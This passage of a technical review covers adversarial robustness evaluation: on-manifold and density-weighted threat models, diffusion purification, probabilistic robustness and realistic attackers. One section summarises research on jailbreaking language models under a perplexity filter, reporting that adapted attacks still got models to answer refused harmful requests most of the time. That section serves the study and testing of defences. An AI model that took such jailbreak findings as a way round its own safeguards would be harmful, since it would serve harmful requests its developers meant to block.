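$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),y_i\big)+\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\zeta)),y_i\big)\Big].$$

The pixel attack adds δ to the decoded image, with a budget ε of 4/255. The latent attack adds ζ to the code before decoding, with a budget η of 0.02. These are the accuracies of four networks on OM-ImageNet. The pixel column counts an image as correct only if it survives three different attacks, and the last four columns are for attacks that none of the networks saw in training:

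| Training | Clean | Pixel | Latent | Fog | Snow | JPEG | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.70% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.80% | 7.23% | 19.76% | 46.39% | 10.23% | 41.98% |
| Latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.10% | 27.53% | 22.39% | 28.38% | 0.49% | 5.92% |
| Both | 77.96% | 36.66% | 20.53% | 31.78% | 51.19% | 14.31% | 51.36% |

Of the four networks, the one trained on latent attacks does best against on-manifold attacks but has almost no resistance to attacks within a norm ball. Compared with training on pixel attacks alone, training on both scores about 2 points lower against pixel attacks and 13 points higher against latent ones. The clean and latent scores for ordinary and pixel training are identical to those that Xiao and colleagues later reported for ImageNet, so these scores almost certainly come from the same experiment.

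Lin and colleagues do not report what share of images survive both the pixel and the latent attack, but for the dual network it is at most 20.53%. An attacker limited to a density-weighted ball could also move along the manifold and then slightly off it, and neither attack searches for such inputs.

Averaged over six unseen attacks, including two not shown in the table, the dual network scores 6.2 points higher than the network trained on pixel attacks. It is also 4.65 points more accurate on unaltered images, which could explain much of the smaller gains on individual attacks, but the gains against fog (12 points) and ℓ2 attacks (9 points) are too large to be explained this way.

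The dual network kept its advantage on the original photographs, which lie off the generator's manifold. It again gained an average of 6.2 points across the same six attacks, but lost 2.7 points against the pixel attack. The average excludes a seventh attack, in the ℓ1 norm, because the adversarially trained networks have identical scores for it on both sets of images, which suggests a copying error. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, found the advantage on natural photographs "much less clear", but may have been judging an earlier draft. The meta-reviewer, whose comments are on the NeurIPS page for *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), did not believe that the defence works and gave no reason, but thought that OM-ImageNet was an interesting idea.

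### Staying near the manifold to protect rare classes

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, keep the training attack near the data but test in an ordinary norm ball. They work with datasets in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. They argue that when a class has few examples, an unrestricted attack drifts into regions with no data, and the network learns unstable boundaries there. Their attack therefore pays a penalty for drifting:

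$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,d_y\big(\varphi(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here φ(x + δ) is the features that the network computes from the attacked image, d_y is the squared distance from those features to the nearest output of a small generator for class y, and λ weights the penalty. Each class has its own generator, so a class is not penalised simply for being rare, as it would be under a distance based on the density of the whole dataset. Training also pushes the angles between the classifier's weights for different classes towards being equal, so that common classes do not reduce the space left for rare ones.

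On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many training images as its smallest, the method's accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.6%, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method. On the rarest classes, it was 20.0%, compared with 16.1%. The manifold penalty alone raised accuracy on the rare classes from 12.1% to 15.8%. However, another table lists lower overall scores for the same setting, both for the method (31.5%) and for the earlier ones. The method leads the best earlier one by about 3 points in both tables, so the lead is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

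The generators may not describe a manifold at all. Xian and colleagues train each one to minimise the average squared distance between its output for a random code and the features of a random image from the class. As written, this formula is minimised by outputting the class's average features for every code, which would reduce the manifold to a single point. A constant generator could not explain why results improved when they searched longer for the nearest output, so their implementation may differ from the formula.

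They also claim to prove that the loss under an unrestricted norm-ball attack exceeds their training objective by at most an amount proportional to 1/λ. The proof assumes that regions far from the manifold hold negligible probability. But that assumption only describes where data fall, and an attacker can deliberately choose inputs in those regions. In the two-band example, an ℓ2 attacker could cross a boundary that lies in nearly empty space from almost every point in the lower band.

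A second problem is that the proof adds the penalty that the training objective subtracts. With subtraction, an adversarial example at distance C from the manifold can have a loss up to λC above the objective. The experimental gains do not depend on the theorem, because AutoAttack was not restricted to the manifold.

### Purification moves the input instead

Purification uses a generative model to move an input towards dense regions before an unmodified classifier labels it. In diffusion purification, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022 as DiffPure, a diffusion model adds noise to the image over t steps and then removes it over another t steps. The usual explanation is that the noise masks the attacker's changes, and the denoising recovers something close to the original image.

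Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion-based purification does not recover the original image. On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, purification increased the average ℓ2 distance between attacked and clean images from 1.08 to 3.64. The largest ℓ2 change the budget allows is about 1.74. The distance increased about as much for images with harmless random noise, from 1.00 to 3.60, so the increase has little to do with the attack. Purification also reduced the attacked images' SSIM, a measure of visible similarity to the originals that equals 1 for identical images, from 0.965 to 0.796.

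A purified image could be far from the original and still look more like typical data. To test whether this explains robustness, Liu and Wei measured the FID between purified and clean images. In a variant that denoises without adding noise, robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0% between t = 20 and t = 150, while FID worsened from 0.150 to 0.201. In the full process, FID and robustness improved together.

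Distance in the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, was no better as a guide to robustness. Short purification moved attacked images closer to the clean ones, while long purification moved them further away but gave much more robustness. Neither measure can therefore replace testing a defence with an attack.

### Compression explains the protection

The amount by which purification shrinks differences between inputs did predict robustness. Liu and Wei fixed the random numbers that the diffusion model uses, then purified many slightly different copies of an image. The copies' average distance from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. When the random numbers varied, it grew to 3.28. The classifier thus receives an image some way from the original, but with most of the attacker's change removed.

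They call the ratio of the difference after purification to the difference before it the compression rate, so a lower rate means more shrinkage. In the full process, a rate of 0.55 went with a robust accuracy of 0.1%, and a rate of 0.20 with 35.3%. From the compression rate and the size of the smallest changes that fool the unprotected classifier, they predicted robust accuracy for three versions of purification:

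| Version, with fixed random numbers and t = 100 | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, then denoising | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Denoising only | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Denoising without fresh randomness | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The two overestimates are unsurprising, because Liu and Wei measured compression with random noise, and an attacker can look for directions that shrink less.

In a Gaussian cloud of data, moving a point by h times the score multiplies its deviation from the centre by 1 − h/σ² in a direction with standard deviation σ. If the standard deviation is 1 along the data and 0.1 off it, and h = 0.001, then after 50 steps about 95% of a deviation along the data remains, but only 0.5% of a deviation off it. Liu and Wei derive a similar result for diffusion models and find the same pattern when they track a random perturbation through the denoising steps.

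Purification mainly removes changes that move an input off the data manifold, which a density-weighted threat model already counts as large. It can help a lot against attacks in a norm ball, where most directions lead off the manifold. It may add almost nothing in a density-weighted ball that confines the attacker to the manifold, because it leaves the remaining attacks nearly intact. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

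### How the scores fell

The early scores for diffusion purification were far too high, mainly because of its randomness. A gradient attack on a random system computes its gradient from one set of random numbers, but the classifier then uses another. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first four figures are earlier results as Liu and Wei report them, and the last three are their own, on 1,000 images with a different diffusion model from DiffPure's:

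| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original DiffPure paper, AutoAttack with estimated gradients | 70.64% |
| Re-evaluation with full gradients, averaged over random draws | 46.84% |
| Another re-evaluation | 45.83% |
| Re-evaluation with fixed random numbers | 16.8% |
| Liu and Wei, PGD with fresh random numbers | 71.9% |
| Liu and Wei, PGD averaged over 15 random draws | 59.3% |
| Liu and Wei, PGD with fixed random numbers | 23.7% |

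Liu and Wei explain why averaging helps so little. Perturbations computed for two different sets of random numbers had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaged perturbations had a correlation of 0.17 with the one that works best against the actual random numbers, so the attack was still aimed mostly at a different system.

The scores of 59.3% and 23.7% apply to attackers with different knowledge. If the defender draws new random numbers for every input and keeps them secret, an attacker cannot run the version with fixed random numbers, and 23.7% is too pessimistic for a single attempt. But many attackers can try again. If the system labels an attacked image correctly on 90% of independent draws, the attacker has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. An evaluation should give both scores and say how many attempts the attacker gets.

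### Weighting failures by how likely they are

The tests so far check whether any allowed input fools the classifier, while others account for how likely such an input is. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) introduced an early method that focuses on failures that might occur in use. The method starts from images that are common in a learned feature space and on which the classifier seems fragile, then searches near each one for errors caused by changes that are hard to see.

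Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random perturbation leaves the classifier's answer correct. It depends on the distribution of the noise, which testers rarely know and usually assume to be uniform or Gaussian. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, instead search a family P of distributions for the most harmful one:

$$\inf_{\omega\in P}\ \Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

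Every distribution in P must stay inside the norm ball. Wang and colleagues use mixtures of a few Gaussians, whose centres and spreads can depend on the image. They generate the noise at low resolution and enlarge it to fit. These are their scores for the network ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255:

| Dataset | Uniform noise | Worst learned noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.60% | 88.32% | 9.27% |
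| CIFAR-100 | 98.60% | 74.17% | 3.85% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.17% | 60.16% | 2.76% |

The scores under noise are higher than the networks' clean accuracy, so they presumably cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. All three networks score almost perfectly under uniform noise but differ widely under the learned noise, which is still far less damaging than a deliberate attack.

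The choice of the distribution family P determines how close the score is to ordinary robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove that the score equals robust accuracy if P is unrestricted, because the worst distribution can put all its probability on one adversarial example. If P is restricted, the score roughly measures the size of the region where the model fails. The reported score is an upper estimate because the search may miss the worst distribution, just as robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper estimate because the attack may miss adversarial examples.

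The learned distribution is also not the data density. It favours noise that fools the classifier, whether or not the resulting image is plausible. We could instead weight each failure in the ball by the density p:

$$\frac{\int_{S(x)}\mathbf 1\{f(x')\ne y\}\,p(x')\,dx'}{\int_{S(x)}p(x')\,dx'}.$$

For a point on the lower centre line of the two-band example, this weighted failure rate is below one in three million at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, although an attacker can reach the boundary by moving the point up by 0.05. An average like this suits a tester who worries about accidents, but it gives little weight to the rare failures that an attacker looks for.

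### Whose density model?

A test under a density-weighted distance needs a density model, and a purifier already contains one. If a laboratory uses the same model for both, the model's errors can go unnoticed. Suppose the model wrongly assigns a very low density to images of horses in fog. Adding fog to a horse photograph will then count as a very large change, so the attack will avoid it, and a photograph that is already foggy can be changed only slightly within the distance limit. The purifier will tend to remove fog before the image reaches the classifier. The defence could get an excellent robustness score without anyone testing how it handles fog, and only clean accuracy on foggy photographs might reveal the problem.

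Testing a defence with a separate density model helps, especially if the testers fit that model to different data and finalise it before they see the defence. Two models trained on the same fog-free photographs would both misjudge the density of foggy ones, even if their architectures were very different.

Testers must also decide whether an attacker may exploit errors in the density model. For images, this model is a neural network, and a gradient-based attack will find places where the network overestimates the density. If β is large enough to keep attacks near the data, even small errors can make the weighted length of some paths far too short.

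Testers can treat the learned density model as the definition of the distance. Any input within the budget is then allowed if its true label is unchanged, however odd it looks. This makes the test reproducible, but a defence may score lower because of faults in the density model. Alternatively, testers can treat the model as an estimate of the true density and accept a successful attack only if it is also within the budget under an independent model. The attack then has to search under both limits. If testers instead discard finished attacks that fail the second check, they will overestimate robustness, as happened with the Projected Displacement scores.

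### Matching budgets

Lin and colleagues give latent attacks a budget of 0.02 in StyleGAN's codes and pixel attacks a budget of 4/255. These budgets have no common unit, and they do not explain how the two correspond. Readers can use their table to compare how well networks resist the same attack, but not to conclude that latent attacks are stronger than pixel attacks.

When we switch from an ℓ2 test to a density-weighted one, the change in a classifier's score depends on how we match the two budgets. In the two-band example with the boundary 0.03 above the lower centre line, the classifier scored 53% at a density-weighted budget of 0.1. If we match how far an attack can move along the band, the ℓ2 budget is 0.1 and the ℓ2 score is 50%, so the switch appears to raise the score by 3 points. If we match how far an attack can move across the band, the ℓ2 budget is 0.032 and the ℓ2 score is about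 71%, so the switch appears to lower the score by about 18 points.

To match budgets across distances, testers could choose for each distance the largest budget at which people still give, say, 95% of the attacked images their original label. This fits the requirement that the label stay the same, but it needs human judges. Testers could instead choose budgets that reduce a fixed reference network to the same accuracy, which avoids the need for judges but makes the result depend on that network. Scores at many budgets are more informative than either method, since one defence may lead at small budgets and another at large ones.

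### A failed attack or a hard search?

An attack can fail because the ball contains no errors or because the search missed them. The search can miss errors even in a norm ball. Wang and colleagues describe no defence, yet their ResNet-18 kept 23.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack at 8/255. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. The networks differ, but the gap suggests that the PGD attack was too weak.

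A density-weighted ball adds another way for a test to miss errors. The density-weighted length of the shortest path an algorithm has found is only an upper bound on the distance. If that length exceeds the ball's radius, a shorter path may still exist, and a tester who excludes the input may overestimate the classifier's robustness because the search missed that path.

The density-weighted distance also has a lower bound, which is the ℓ2 distance if we scale the density to a maximum of 1. An input whose ℓ2 distance exceeds the budget is therefore outside the ball. If the budget falls between an input's lower and upper bounds, we cannot tell whether the input is inside the ball. Counting the adversarial examples among such inputs would show how much of a score depends on the path search.

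Several other checks take less work. With a large enough budget, an attack should bring accuracy close to zero, and more steps and restarts should not change the score much. Testers can also take adversarial examples found by other methods, including latent attacks, and measure the length of a path from the original input to each one. If the path fits the budget, the main attack should also have succeeded on that input. On two-dimensional data with a known density, testers can search the whole ball on a fine grid and compare the result with the attack's.

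### A proposed reporting protocol

No benchmark has adopted the following protocol. It is a proposal that turns the problems above into things to report:

1. **The distance.** Publish β, the coordinates, the reference density, the trained density model and the path-finding method, and fix them before testing any defence.
2. **Shared parts.** List any data, weights or architecture that the defence and the threat model have in common, and repeat the test with a density model that the defender did not supply.
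3. **Errors in the density model.** Give one score that lets the attacker exploit them and one that requires a second model to confirm each attack, with a new search under both limits.
4. **Budgets.** Plot accuracy against budget for norm-ball, latent and density-weighted attacks, state the rule used to match them, and have people check the labels of a sample of attacked images.
5. **The whole system.** Attack the classifier and any purifier together with full gradients. For random defences, report scores with fixed and fresh random numbers, and the number of attempts allowed.
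6. **The search.** Report the effect of larger budgets and longer attacks, the result of starting from known adversarial examples, and the number of undecided inputs.
7. **Who is protected.** Give separate scores for rare classes and low-density inputs, whose balls may be much smaller, and the share of images that survive every attack.

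## Whether real attackers stay near the data

A density-weighted budget limits only the tester's attack. A real attacker who controls a classifier's input can submit television static, or a photograph with a faint pattern over every pixel, even if such inputs rarely occur in the data. In the two-band example, such an attacker could easily cross the nearby boundary that got a near-perfect density-weighted score.

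The path-cost definition also counts intermediate inputs that an attacker never submits. Suppose a dataset has many photographs of horses from the side and many from the front, but few from angles in between. The density-weighted distance from a side view to a front view could be very large, even though either photograph would look ordinary. If a person or a program rejects odd inputs, the density-floor set better describes which inputs the attacker can use.

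### Rules that follow the attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that the rules of a security test should follow what attackers can do and want to do. By that standard, they find the norm ball unconvincing too. Well over fifty papers on defences had used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it within a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, the situation closest to those rules, and could not find a compelling one. They sort attackers by what they may submit. The last column of this table applies their categories to density, which they do not discuss:

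| What the attacker may submit | Example | Would a density limit fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | No compelling example found | Unclear |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Getting a pirated boxing match past a copyright detector | Poorly, since viewers tolerate obvious changes |
| Any input that looks real to a person | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera and human guards | Fairly well, as a floor on the final input's density |
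| Any input with a required content or function | Spam and malware | Partly, since the input has to work but need not be common |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | No |

Only the first two kinds of attacker start from a given input. A spammer can write a message from scratch, in which case there is no original to measure a distance from, density-weighted or otherwise.

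Attackers also tend to choose the easiest method. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Even without vandals, the cars have to cope with signs blown down by the wind.

The simplest attack in the paper is the test set attack, which leaves the images unchanged and relies on the classifier's ordinary errors. Many defences make this attack more effective because they reduce clean accuracy. It succeeds on 5.2% of images against the undefended network and 12.9% against the adversarially trained network from 2017, according to the CIFAR-10 leaderboard figures given earlier.

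Whether a defence is worth that cost depends on how often attackers turn up. If a share q of inputs comes from norm-ball attackers, a network's overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

The 2017 network beats the undefended one only if q is above about 15%. The threshold is about 1.5% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which loses far less clean accuracy. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, favours comparisons of this kind. He adds that security also depends on how easily attackers can find an error, how reliably they can repeat it, and whether it works on other models. None of these depends directly on how common the input is.

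Gilmer and colleagues accept research on small perturbations, but they ask researchers either to name a realistic attacker or to give a reason other than security for doing it. Goodfellow and two co-authors had proposed the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues say the solutions have not carried over. One MNIST defence had survived many attempts to break it inside its ℓ∞ ball, but its accuracy was 0% against an attack that only had to keep the digit recognisable.

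Density-weighted distances are easier to justify for research than for security. Whether a classifier makes errors close to real data is a reasonable research question even if nobody is attacking the classifier, but a security claim requires a system that somehow keeps attackers near the data.

### Inputs that have to work

Some systems keep attackers near the data through rules their inputs must obey. In a record of network traffic, for example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. An attacker who changes one of these figures has to change another to match, and most changes in a norm ball break the rule.

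Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, used the data to estimate which changes are realistic. They trained networks against perturbations δ with ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω sets how much each kind of change costs. In one version, Ω comes from the covariance matrix Σ of the class that the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless programs. This makes the limit a Mahalanobis distance. It also sets a floor on a density, because a Gaussian density f with mean zero and covariance Σ satisfies

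$$\log f(\delta)=C-\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where C is a constant. However, f(δ) measures how typical the change is, and says little about the altered input x + δ. A typical change to an already unusual program can still produce a program unlike any in the data.

Erdemir and colleagues tested the networks on attacks that other researchers had designed for each task. To compare the training methods fairly, they matched the average ℓ2 size of the training perturbations. The table gives the share of attacks that each network withstood:

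| Task and average training perturbation | Ordinary training | Uniform limit | Covariance limit | Only features that the attacks alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware, 6.7 | 73% | 86.3% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Windows malware, 25 | 73% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| PDF malware, 1 | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% | not tested |
| Credit applications, 0.3 | 60% | 66.4% | 69.0% | not tested |
| Twitter spam, 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 67.9% | not tested |
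| Twitter spam, 0.7 | 17.5% | 89.6% | 89.1% | not tested |
| Twitter spam, 1 | 17.5% | 87.3% | 92.5% | not tested |

The covariance limit usually did better than the uniform one. Erdemir and colleagues say their non-uniform limits did better in every case, but the spam result at 0.7 is an exception. The gain of 2.6 points in the credit test is also small, since it amounts to about four of the 155 attacked applications.

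Erdemir and colleagues got their best results on Windows malware (last column) by perturbing only the groups of features that these attacks were known to alter. At the largest perturbation size, this beat the covariance limit by nearly 7 points, while the covariance limit beat the uniform one by less than 1. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' argument that the rules should be based on what attackers actually do.

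Realism may not explain all of the covariance limit's advantage. On the spam task, networks trained with it also withstood ordinary uniform attacks better than networks trained on uniform attacks, although we would expect the opposite. In one comparison, they withstood 61.75% of these attacks, against 30.5% for the uniformly trained networks. The covariance method may have trained on some larger perturbations, because only the average size was matched.

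In these experiments, the covariance limit applied only during training, and the test attacks did not have to obey it. Erdemir and colleagues also used the limit to define which changes to an input their robustness proofs had to cover. For one spam detector, the share of inputs with such a proof rose from 34.7% under the uniform limit to 80.2% under the covariance limit. The network was the same in both cases, so the increase does not show how well it would withstand a real spammer.

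Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether training on unrealistic examples can protect against realistic ones. If it can, defenders would save a lot of computing time, because a realistic malware example took 45.3 seconds to generate and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds.

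For text, their unrealistic examples contained misspelt words and their realistic ones contained synonyms. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelt examples but only 7.3% of the successful ones with synonyms. For botnet traffic, meaning traffic from networks of hijacked computers, the unrealistic examples came from ordinary PGD and all broke the rules of the data. These are the accuracies under a realistic attack:

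| Task | No defence | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Training on unrealistic examples protected the botnet detector completely but protected the text classifiers much less than training on realistic ones did. Generating four times as many misspelt examples did not help. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that unrealistic examples failed to protect the Windows malware detector.

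They suggest that training on unrealistic examples helps when those examples move inputs in similar directions to realistic ones, and about as far. This fits malware, where both the directions and the distances differed, but it does not explain why botnet traffic was protected so much better than text. The directions were about equally similar in both, and the distances matched more closely for text, even though protection there was only partial. For the Neris botnet traffic, the realistic attack moved inputs about four times as far as PGD did. Their other explanation for the text results is more convincing. The misspelt examples clustered in a few places in the network's features, so training on them did not cover many of the places that synonyms reach.

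Dyrmishi and colleagues define a realistic input as one that works or makes sense, which does not require high density. Erdemir and colleagues do treat a perturbation as more realistic if its Gaussian density is higher, but the Windows malware attacks in their tests had to keep the program working, not make it typical. New malware can obey every rule of its file format and still resemble nothing in the training data. Its writer may even prefer this, since the detector has seen few similar examples. Constraints therefore justify excluding inputs that cannot exist, but not assigning larger distances to inputs that are merely rare.

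### A density limit for text

A system can also keep attackers near the data by rejecting unlikely inputs. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues build a threat model around such a filter in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024). A jailbreak is a text that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks read like normal prose and others contain gibberish, so comparing only their success rates can be misleading.

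The filter estimates how likely a text is from counts of neighbouring tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a collection of a trillion tokens, Boreiko and colleagues estimated P(w_n | w_{n−1}), the probability that token w_n follows token w_{n−1}. For each stretch of eight tokens, they compute the perplexity

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

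which is high when the pairs of tokens are rare. The attacker may submit only texts whose perplexity stays below 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of natural text. This is a density floor, with no original text and no path. It is also lenient. A model that chose every token at random from the 32,000 in the vocabulary they used would give any text a perplexity of 32,000.

Boreiko and colleagues preferred counts to a neural network's estimate of perplexity partly because attackers can fool a network. A table of counts has no such hidden weaknesses, and anyone can look up which pair of tokens made a text improbable. But counts are a crude measure of how natural a text is, since a sentence can be nonsense even if every pair of neighbouring words is common.

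They compared five attacks on ten open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, before and after adapting each attack to the filter. The filter would have blocked the original versions of the two attacks with the highest average success. After adaptation, the strongest attack's average success rate fell only from 89% to 82%, and the second strongest's from 28% to 24%. Both still did better than the attacks designed to write fluent text, one of which stayed at 13%. The largest drop for the strongest attack was on Llama 2 7B, from 82% to 63%.

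The density limit was a real constraint on attackers because the filter enforced it, but it ruled out few of the attacks that mattered. Testing the filter only against the original attacks would have made it look far more effective than it was.

Image systems could reject low-density inputs in the same way, or purify them, but density is much harder to estimate for photographs than for pairs of tokens. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that researchers have broken many detectors of adversarial images by attacking the detector along with the classifier. If an image service accepts every upload and nobody looks at the results, its attackers have no reason to stay near the data.

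### Errors that matter without an attacker

Errors far from the data can matter even if every user is honest. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. An honest designer who optimises an image to get a network's highest "cat" rating can end up with one far from any photograph of a cat.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran searches of this kind to find out what networks accept as a cat or a truck. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network is that confident. They then measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

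$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. For CLIP at full resolution, samples for ordinary prompts had a ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. A prompt of random letters gave much the same result. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a network's "cat" region fills so much of the input space that every photograph of a dog is close to it.

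They tested this explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, and found that networks with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios. The ratio of the most robust networks was still about 250. Samples from four of the networks show how the images changed:

| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | What the samples looked like | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Noise | About 3,060 |
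| 43.21% | Noise | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| 60.04% | A few recognisable dogs and horses | 307 for dogs, 289 for horses |
| 71.07% | A few recognisable horses, dogs and deer | 140 for horses, 133 for dogs, 80 for deer |

Random noise was also farther from the perceptual manifolds with lower ratios. The squared ℓ2 distance fell from about 600 at the lowest ratios towards zero at the highest.

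These results show a strong association, but the sampling method may account for part of it. Each search starts from noise, which varies equally in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise and their ratio is close to the maximum. A robust network needs a larger change, which leaves less of the noise intact. The ratio and the distance may therefore both reflect how far noise has to move before the network becomes confident. Strictly speaking, the region has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, because a small enough change to any input in the region keeps the probability above 0.9.

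The comparison with people is also indirect, because the figure of 10 describes photographs in the dataset, and people can recognise horses in drawings and grainy pictures too. The true human figure is probably higher, but it would have to be about 300 times higher to match the ordinary network.

Even with these reservations, the samples show a failure that a density-weighted test would miss. An ordinary network classifies near-noise images as cats with high confidence, and those images lie too far from any photograph to fall within a budget that keeps the attack near the data.

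Robustness away from the data, or off-manifold robustness, may also make a network easier to interpret. Researchers often look at the gradient of a network's output with respect to the pixels to see which parts of an image affected its answer. For ordinary networks this gradient tends to look like noise, but some robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients, which people can recognise as parts of the object. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes the difference to off-manifold robustness.

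The geometry makes this plausible. The gradient's component in any direction is the rate at which the output changes in that direction. If moving off the manifold barely changes the output, the gradient has to lie mostly along the manifold, where changes look like differences between real images. In the CIFAR-10 measurements by Shamir and colleagues, the whole perturbation was 5.59 times as long as its on-manifold part, an on-manifold share of 18%. If training made the off-manifold part of a gradient with the same proportions ten times smaller and didn't change the on-manifold part, that share would rise to 88%. Adversarial training in an ordinary norm ball tends to shrink the off-manifold part because its attacks mostly leave the manifold. Training in a density-weighted ball would lose much of this benefit if the budget kept the attacks close to the data.
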